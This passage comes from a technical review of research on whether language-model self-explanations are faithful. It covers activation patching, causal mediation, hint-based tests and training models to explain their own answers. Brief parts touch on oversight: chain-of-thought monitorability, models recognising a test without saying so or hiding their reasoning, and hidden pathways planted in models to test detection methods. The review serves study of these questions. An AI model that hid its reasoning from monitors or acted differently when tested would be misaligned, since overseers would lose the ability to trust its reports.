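A model can also explain a decision by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models to base their edits on a rationale made the explanations more convincing but less accurate. The edits were smaller and agreed better with human judgements of what was relevant, but they were less likely to change the decision.

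Training can raise simulatability directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning, before they answered, that let an observer predict their answers to altered questions. The observer's score rose by 35 points when the alteration removed a hint in favour of one option, but by only 2 on more general alterations. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an option. Models that had learned to report whatever influenced their answers should have improved on those hints too, so the training may have taught them something narrower about how to describe the hints they had seen.

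### Changing the wording around a report

Semantic invariance testing changes only the language around a situation, so a report about the situation should stay the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which software rejected every data submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool was described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state, but it did nothing.

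After a model used this tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Claude's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the first tool and did not change after the neutral one. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. The description alone was enough to lower ratings, which fell by 1.29 points even when the tool's response was neutral. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on task progress did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Claude stopped using the tool when given this instruction.

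These ratings therefore do not reliably track progress on the task, but they might still track something inside the model. Szeider compares the result to a placebo, which may really reduce a patient's pain and so make a report of less pain accurate. The tool's description may likewise have changed an internal state that the model then reported correctly. A pass would also have been hard to interpret, because a model could count the rejections in the conversation and convert the count into a rating. The tool's description would not affect that rating, but the rating also would not depend on any variable that drove the model's actions.

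### Editing a written intermediate step

A model may write a checklist or a series of steps before it answers, and readers may assume that the answer depends on them. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this by editing the steps. In one task, a model graded a student's chemistry answer by marking each item in a rubric true or false and then giving a score. The score is calculated from the rubric by addition, so each edited rubric has exactly one correct score. In the other tasks, the model checked a claim through sub-questions, checked a statement by querying a table, and traced a short program line by line.

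One study measured how often a model's answer matched its own written steps, and how often it matched them both before and after an edit to those steps. Averaged over 12 models, the second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first on three of the four tasks. Answers from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its program trace 74% of the time, but matched it both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result from the program without using the trace.

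A model might also fail because it cannot do the last step, such as adding up the rubric. When Somov and colleagues gave models a tool that did this step, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation, though they think capable models were ignoring the trace on the program task. The tool also makes the test easier, because the model only has to copy the edited steps into it to get the matching answer.

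If the answer follows the edit to the written steps, the steps are a cause of the answer. If it does not, and the calculation is easy enough, the earlier match probably arose in another way. The steps and the answer may have depended on the same internal variable, or the model may have worked out each separately from the input. Editing the text cannot distinguish these cases.

### Why these tests cannot settle the question

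An explanation can leave out a cause that shaped it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and collected reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning. The model still gave the hinted answer a higher probability than it did with reasoning written without a hint, so the hint must have changed the reasoning, which then affected the answer. They call such explanations incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, they used another model to detect mentions of the hint, and it found only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

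GPT-5.2's explanation of its moral choice could be a similar case. The choice and the stated principle may both have depended on the pedestrians' genders, even though gender did not appear in the explanation. If so, the failure to predict the second choice from the explanation would show that the explanation was misleading, but not that a separate mechanism produced it.

Conversely, two separate computations can respond identically to every change in the input, as the toy network's third hidden unit illustrated. One part of a network might use a patient's age to reach a diagnosis while another uses it to write the explanation, and no set of test questions would reveal that the two parts are separate. Parcalabescu and Frank make this argument about all such tests, including their own. They say the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and that the pathways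 to the answer and the explanation "may not even share parameters".

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that these tests reveal something about a model's reasoning. If changing an input changes the answer, the answer depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. The paper also warns that looking inside a network is not necessarily more reliable, since one well-known method for finding a model's knowledge in its activations often picked up unrelated features. This is a good defence of using the tests to check whether an explanation names the right inputs, but it does not answer the objection about separate pathways, because an explanation can name the right inputs whichever pathway produced it.

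### When prediction is enough

For some purposes the mechanism may not matter. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but an accurate statement of it would tell people when the model was likely to refuse too much or too little. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a reasoning step reflects the computation behind the output from whether a monitor that reads the text can detect some behaviour in new cases better than a baseline can. Text can help a monitor in this way without reflecting the computation.

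Prediction is enough when new cases resemble those where it has already been checked. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that checking a simulation against real outcomes may suffice for situations that people can test, but that judging its results for a new kind of intervention requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a model's answers to ordinary questions may stop predicting them after further training changes how the model reaches those answers.

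Users also need to tolerate some errors, because the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are averages. The researchers warn that an average may not be adequate where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and the researchers leave open how the results relate to settings where a model might try to hide it.

People who can run the altered prompt themselves may not need the model's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that explanations are most valuable when no such check is available, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. If a model's explanations are right when people can check them, that is some evidence that they will also be right in such a case. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model produces both kinds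 of explanation in the same way, which inputs and outputs alone cannot establish.

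## Causal mediation and activation patching for two outputs

A researcher with access to a network's internal variables can change one and measure the effect on both the answer and the report. These measurements come from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease being treated. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator.

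Let x* mean no drug and x mean the drug. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes with the drug, and Z(x*) the amount without it. Y(x, Z(x*)) is then the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The three effects, averaged over patients, are:

total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

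The indirect effect is hard to measure in people. A doctor would have to give an untreated patient the dose of aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment, but can learn that dose only by treating the patient. Researchers don't have this problem with a network, because they can run it on the same input any number of times.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In other systems they may not. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and neither the drug nor aspirin works without the other. The direct and indirect effects are then both zero, although the treatment cures the patient. The relation that always holds combines effects in opposite directions:

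total effect (x* to x) = direct effect (x* to x) − indirect effect (x to x*)

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and described this as an unexplored use of mediation analysis. Their mediators were individual neurons and attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer). After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had for "man".

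The effects were concentrated in a few parts of the network. On one set of sentences about pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

### The patching algorithm

Activation patching measures indirect effects in the same way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

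1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

The clean run is the donor here and the corrupted run is the recipient. The researcher repeats the third step for each site of interest, such as the residual stream at one layer and token position.

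Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised logit difference is:

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that brings the logit difference all the way back to its clean value scores 1. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the NLD is 6/8, or 0.75. The numerator is the indirect effect through the site, and the denominator is the total effect. The values for different sites need not add up to 1, partly because an early site and a late one may lie on the same path and carry the same information.

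The choice of prompt pair determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" reveals where the model handles the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian reveals where it handles the language. Patching a component that does the same thing in both runs has no measurable effect, however important the component is.

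### Restoring and removing an activation

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the output. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can give different results, using a component C that depends on A and B, both of which are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

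| How C works | Restore A alone | Remove A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Output breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Output restored | No effect |

Pearl's equation explains why restoring an activation and removing it can give different results. Restoring the activation measures the indirect effect through it. Removing it leaves only the direct effect, so the effect lost is the total effect minus the direct effect. The two measurements are guaranteed to be equal only in a linear network, so researchers who run just one of them can miss a component.

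Path patching is a more selective version of activation patching, in which the patch reaches only one chosen later component. It can show whether A affects C directly or only through B. Similarly, when the model writes a report after its answer, the researcher has to keep the printed answer the same in every run, as in the toy network.

### Patching part of an activation

An activation usually encodes many variables, and a researcher may want to replace only one. "Interchange intervention" is often another name for activation patching, but it also has a stricter use. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as "the option that the hint named". They then swap the part of the activation that is supposed to hold this variable and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. If the variable lies along a direction v of length 1,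 the patched activation is:

a patched = a recipient + (v · a donor − v · a recipient) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v, but not the network, to make the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible.

Running the model once for every site is slow in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by treating the rest of the network as linear:

effect ≈ (a donor − a recipient) · (gradient of LD with respect to a)

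The gradient measures how much LD would respond to a tiny change in each number in the activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for every site. The gradient-based estimate is poor where the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation, so researchers should check important sites with real patches.

### Reading two outputs from one patch

To extend the method, a researcher gives the model the same text followed by a request for either an answer or a report. They patch a site in the shared text, measure the NLD of each output, and repeat for many sites. An output's effect profile is its list of NLDs across the sites. If the outputs depend on the same internal variable, the sites that carry it should affect both.

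Guo and colleagues used this procedure on pairs of questions with the same hint. Removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They patched activations between the two questions at matching layers and positions, then calculated the correlation between the effects on the answer and the effects on the model's prediction of whether its answer would change.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, studied explanations written as ordinary sentences. They computed one grid of effects for the answer, with a cell for each token and layer, and another for the explanation, averaged over all its words. They compared the grids by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the effects. Averaging makes long explanations manageable, but it mixes words that depend on the reasoning with words that would be needed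 for grammar anyway.

The following example uses invented numbers. A prompt contains a tutor's suggestion, a question, a list of options and a reminder of the suggestion. The suggestion and reminder both name C in the donor run and B in the recipient run. The model has to either answer the question or report which option the suggestion pushed it towards. Both outputs are measured as the logit of C minus the logit of B. The table gives the NLD of the answer and of three possible reports.

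| Site | Answer | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option named in the suggestion, layer 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Option named in the suggestion, layer 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Option named in the reminder, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Last word of the question, layer 16 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Last word of the options, layer 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
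| Last word of the prompt, layer 16 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Correlation with the answer, all sites** | | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.88 |
| **Correlation with the answer, last three sites** | | 0.97 | −0.85 | −0.04 |

Report 1 has nearly the same profile as the answer. Both depend on the suggestion and respond to the same later site, the last word of the question. Report 2 depends on the reminder, so its profile is very different. But because the reminder always names the same option as the suggestion, Report 2 would match the answer on every ordinary prompt, as the toy network's report did when it copied h2.

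Report 3 depends on the same word as the answer, but through a different path. Its correlation with the answer is 0.88 across all six sites because patching the suggestion in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, which changes both outputs. The correlation disappears when we exclude the sites at the words that differ between the prompts. Cosine similarity across all six sites would also have been misleading, since it is 0.94 for Report 3 and 0.99 for Report 1.

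A real experiment would need far more than three later sites to give a meaningful correlation. Even then, Report 1 and the answer could depend on different information stored at the last word of the question. To measure how much of each effect passes through that site, the researcher could patch the suggestion again while holding the site at its recipient value. To show that both outputs depend on the same variable there, the researcher would need to patch only part of the activation.

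### Backup components

Removing a component can have little effect because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this in language models recalling facts. Disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in models of several sizes and families, although the repair was incomplete. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backups in the original work replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

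The best-known case involves GPT-2 small, which can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, a logit difference of 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

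In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup head can look the same as an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew after they removed the three main heads. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model, a refined form of attribution patching, did so 67% of the time.

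Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, they moved one or two important neurons gradually from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They describe a later component's contribution to the correct answer as a straight line:

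contribution = baseline + γλ

λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway to a full swap and −1 after a full swap. A negative γ means the component opposes the important neurons even in the normal run, so weakening those neurons also weakens the opposition. A component that switched on suddenly would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, though another smooth curve might fit too.

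On either account, removing a component can make two outputs look less related than they are. Suppose an answer and a report both depend on one attention head, but the backups restore only the answer. Removing the head will then damage only the report, as if the answer did not depend on it. Restoring the head's activation in a corrupted run, or removing the backups along with the head, would help reveal the shared dependence.

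### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can also put the network in a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin.

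Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, cause such departures. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A pernicious departure may change an output as predicted, but for the wrong reason.

Patching results also depend on how a researcher corrupts the prompt. An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of important words, while token replacement swaps the words for similar ones. In one test of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found that the largest patching effect was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. They suspected that noise breaks the model's normal processing, and recommend token replacement. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model had to spot an illogical statement. Replacing words reversed the model's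 preference between the two answers, but noise made the answers about equally likely.

Like the noise in Wiegreffe and colleagues' test, an abnormal activation could disrupt two unrelated outputs at once. Researchers can check for this by also patching from unrelated donors.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting pernicious cases. The pathways were silent on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. On a pronoun task, measuring the distance from a patched activation to the nearest normal one did worse than guessing, because patches that worked through the planted pathways tended to be closer to normal. It worked better to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and measure how much of the decision disappeared.

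By this better test, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions on the unmodified models relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. None of the successful patches of a whole activation did. These results are reassuring, but the test misses most cases in which each neuron stays in its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. It detected at most 2.6% of the successes that came from planted pathways of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% when the planted pathways had abnormal individual neuron values.

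### Directions that work through dormant routes

Patching a single direction can also produce what Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Replacing the recipient's whole activation with the donor's therefore has no effect on the output.

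Patching along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1/√2)v, or (0.5, 0.5), to the recipient's activation, because the donor's value along v is 1/√2 and the recipient's is 0. The second number rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes. The direction combines the first number, which varies but has no effect, with the second, which has an effect but doesn't vary, so it only appears to carry the variable.

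Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Using DAS, they found a direction in a feedforward layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Other researchers dispute how often the illusion occurs in practice.

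A useful check is to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have the opposite combined effect. On one benchmark, the median score for DAS was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match a target effect rather than to maximize the effect.

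This problem can make two separate mechanisms look shared. In the toy network whose action copies h1 and whose report copies h2, let both hidden units be 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run. Suppose we train a direction only to change the action as much as possible. The best direction is tilted 22.5 degrees from h1 towards h2. Patching it changes the action by about 1.21, more than the 1 that patching both units would give. It also changes the report by 0.5, even though the report shares no hidden unit with the action and wasn't used in training.

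### Several explanations for the same interventions

Training the direction to change the action by exactly 1 doesn't solve the problem in the toy network, because two directions have that effect. One is h1 alone, which leaves the report unchanged, and the other is an equal mix of h1 and h2, which changes the report by 1. A researcher who measured only the action could not choose between them, although they imply opposite answers to whether the action and report share a mechanism.

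*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same difficulty in small networks for which the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed interchange interventions perfectly, and a single algorithm could pass in several different parts of the network. Liu and Chen note that other work has shown that a flexible enough method of matching activations to variables can match any network to any algorithm.

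Later studies suggest that larger models have related problems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the evidence for particular circuits did not hold up across them. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

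More varied prompt pairs can rule out some explanations. If h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 in the toy network's donor run, and both are 0 in the recipient run, patching h1 alone still changes the action by 1, but patching the equal mix changes it by only 0.5. This test works only if some input gives the two units different values.

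## Patching an answer and its explanation together

Yeo and colleagues call their score for comparing patching profiles Causal Faithfulness. It is the cosine similarity between A, the grid of effects on the answer, and E, the grid for the explanation:

Causal Faithfulness = (A · E) / (|A| |E|)

A score of 1 means that the effects fall on the same words and layers in the same proportions.

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered a question and then explained its answer. For the recipient prompt, the researchers replaced a few important words so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" to "What kind of action". They used 100 examples from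 each of three datasets. CoS-E contains commonsense questions. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in ComVE it identifies a statement that makes no sense.

| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2B chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9B base | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9B chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
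| 27B chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The chat model scored higher than the base model in all nine comparisons, though at 27 billion parameters the difference was only 0.03 on CoS-E and 0.05 on e-SNLI. Yeo and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, the further training that chat models receive, tends to make explanations more faithful. But the prompts also differed, with three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models. A base model may also fail to understand a request to explain its own decision, which would lower its score for reasons largely unrelated to how it reached the answer.

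Part of each score comes from the replaced words. On CoS-E, Yeo and colleagues found that patching these words often had more effect than patching the option the model chose, especially on the explanation. Patching such words will have somewhat similar effects on any two outputs that depend on the question. The scores were also higher when the researchers summed the effects over layers and compared words than when they summed them over words and compared layers. For the 27B chat model on ComVE, the two scores were 0.61 and 0.46. The effects on the answer and explanation therefore matched more closely across words than across layers, but a match across layers is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

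### Training a model to explain its own answers

The Gemma models had no special training in explaining themselves. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B such training, using a hint task like that of Li and colleagues. They produced the labels before training began by running the model on each question with and without the hint. A typical label for the effect of removing the hint was "The response would change to B".

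Training on explanations also changes a model's answers, so the labels can go out of date. Suppose the model originally answers A with the hint and B without it. Its label says that the answer would change to B. If training leads the model to answer B in both cases, an accurate explanation would now be that its answer would not change. To limit this drift, Guo and colleagues added a second term to the loss, called a behavioural regulariser:

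loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

In the first term, q is the request for an explanation and e is the labelled explanation. In the second, p₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of answer y to input x, and p(y | x) is the current model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, and was 1 in the main experiments.

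One term in this loss rewards descriptions of the original model's behaviour, and the other rewards behaving like the original model. Neither rewards the model for describing its current behaviour. The answers still drifted somewhat, and the explanations drifted with them. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

On three tasks, when the old label and the model's current behaviour implied different explanations, the model's explanation favoured its current behaviour more often than not. It did so in 79% of cases on the hint task. The figure was 82% on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an instruction that framed the story as the cue. It was 63% on requests that a model might refuse, with a description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher, as the cue. Refusals were harder because another model had to judge from a free-form response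 whether the model had refused.

Without the regulariser, the result reversed, and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's. The answers had also drifted much further from the original model's. On the hint task, both of the model's answers to a question (with and without the hint) still matched the original model's on about 54% of questions, compared to about 86% with the regulariser.

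To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the trained model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the trained model explained the original. The trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, so it had an advantage in explaining its own behaviour. The fresh copy also explained itself better than it explained the trained model, even though its labels came from that model. Coupling appeared in four other models too, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

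### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues hypothesized that coupling requires the labels to agree with the model's current behaviour through most of training. They first varied λ across five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, the same point at which the model's answers began to stay much closer to the original ones. The labels described the original behaviour, so this result could not show whether coupling required the model to stay close to its labels or to its original behaviour.

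To separate the two, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong explanations. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the current nor the original behaviour well. The model's answers agreed with the original ones about half the time whatever the share of matching labels, so closeness to the original model could not explain the difference.

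The labels can come from another model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's explanation labels agreed with Qwen3-8B's on only 53% of questions. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B entirely on Llama's labels while keeping its answers close to its original ones, its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

This seems to conflict with the 70% threshold, likely because the experiment with rewritten labels used a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) five times higher than usual. At the usual rate, even many wrong labels did little damage, so the threshold probably applies only at the higher rate.

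The researchers also report evidence against their own hypothesis. When they raised the learning rate, the model drifted further from the behaviour that its labels described, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap widened between how well it explained itself and how well it explained the original model. There was no gap at the lowest learning rate they tried.

Another problem came from LoRA, which uses less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters fixed. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. Coupling was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and grew stronger up to 256. The models trained at low ranks had drifted too, so a lack of drift does not explain their lack of coupling. Guo and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate may make the explanation rely on the network's existing machinery for answering,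 but they have not tested this.

Coupling also extended to behaviour for which the model had no explanation labels. In one experiment, the researchers also trained the model to answer invented science questions about things like "the sorvian crystal specimen", but not to explain its answers. It then explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. On new invented questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations, it scored 79.8%. A model without the added training explained this behaviour only at chance level.

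A fixed rule such as "the hint usually changes the answer" could not produce these scores, because a correct explanation also had to name the option the model would choose without the hint. The explanations must have depended on parameters that the answer training had changed. This is good evidence that the model explains its answers using something it learned for answering, but it does not show where in the network this happens.

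### What a correlation of 0.89 establishes

Guo and colleagues searched for the shared part by patching on pairs of questions with the same hint. At each site, they averaged the effects across pairs, separately for the answer and for the "would change" or "would not change" part of the explanation. The correlation between the two averages was 0.89 in the model trained with the regulariser, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and only 0.20 in the original Qwen3-8B.

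A correlation of 0.89 makes it very unlikely that the explanation comes mainly from a separate part of the text, as in the earlier example, where the report depended on a reminder of the tutor's suggestion. The model also could not have copied the explanation from a printed answer, because the request contained the question and hint but not its answer.

The right comparison for 0.89 is 0.527 rather than zero. The model with a correlation of 0.527 gave explanations that matched the original model better than they matched the model itself, so a correlation of that size can arise without coupling.

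Some positions might also matter for almost any output, a possibility that Eftekharizadeh's stricter standard requires researchers to rule out. The last word of a question, for instance, may gather information that the network needs for whatever comes next. The lower correlations in the other two models are evidence against this, since those models had the same kinds of position. But untrained models gave the right explanation only 14% to 18% of the time, so patching the original Qwen3-8B may reveal little about how a working explanation is produced. Training with the regulariser may also have changed which positions matter for every output. A useful control would measure the effects on a third output, such as the subject of the question. If those effects were also closely correlated with the effects on the answer, the 0.89 correlation would be little evidence of a specific link between the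 answer and its explanation.

Because the patches replaced whole activations, their effects on two outputs can correlate perfectly even when the outputs share no variable. Suppose that one site in the toy network holds both h1 and h2, and another site holds neither. The action copies h1 and the report copies h2. If h1 and h2 are both 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, patching the first site changes both outputs by 1 and patching the second changes neither, so the correlation is exactly 1. Guo and colleagues' question pairs have the same limitation, since both the answer and the correct explanation differ between the two questions.

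Averaging can also hide a separation between the two outputs. If patching a site changed only the answer in half of the pairs and only the explanation in the other half, the average effects on the two outputs could still be equal. Correlating the two effects across pairs at each site would reveal the difference. The sites are also not independent, because neighbouring layers at one position carry much of the same residual stream. A few important positions could therefore account for most of the correlation across sites.

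It is also unclear which variable the two outputs share, because the explanation is about what the model would answer without the hint, while the correlation of 0.89 is for the answer it gives with the hint. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis for the answer without the hint, patching the last ten tokens of the prompt. The effects were correlated when they patched from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer would not, but not in the reverse direction. The largest effects were also smaller, at 0.2 instead of 0.4. This version was noisier because the two prompts did not share the patched tokens, and the researchers cannot explain why the direction of patching mattered.

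The network might determine whether to say "would change" mainly by checking whether its answer matches the hint. The answer and the explanation would then share a real internal variable, the option the network is about to choose. But the network would infer the explanation from that choice, not from how much the hint had influenced it. The explanation would be wrong whenever the network would have chosen the hinted option without the hint.

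### Testing the concepts an explanation names

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods such as Causal Faithfulness for finding the parts of a network that contribute to both the answer and its explanation without examining what those parts represent. Its own method looks inside the network for the concepts that an explanation names. The faithfulness score is the share of those concepts that the method finds.

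The researchers used two versions of the test, which support different conclusions. One was for questions that need two steps, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. The researchers used another language model to extract the director's name from the explanation. They then took activations from the last token of the film's title and inserted them into a new prompt that asked the model to describe them. An explanation passed if the director it named appeared in at least one description.

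| Model | Explanations of correct answers that passed | Explanations of wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Like a probe, this version can show that the network represented Bergman, but not that it used Bergman to reach Sweden. If it doesn't find Bergman, the model may have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden, or the decoding method may have missed a representation that was there. Even when the models answered correctly, the method found the correct intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time.

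The other version tests for a causal effect on tasks where a model sorts news articles or contract clauses into categories. For each concept, such as "financial markets", Bhan and colleagues averaged the activations on texts that contained the concept and subtracted the average on texts that did not. The result is a direction, c. They then removed more and more of it from the activation h at the last token:

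h → h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

The researchers fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's chosen category as a function of λ, the strength of the removal. They used the slope as the concept's importance and counted concepts with a reliably positive slope. As the formula is written, a positive slope means that removing the concept made the chosen category more likely, so the sign is presumably reversed somewhere in the calculation.

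Larger models were not reliably more faithful. On news articles that the models classified correctly, 54.6% of named concepts passed for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% for 9B and 74.0% for 27B. On contract clauses, the three Gemma models scored between 53% and 59%, while Mistral 7B scored 94.8%.

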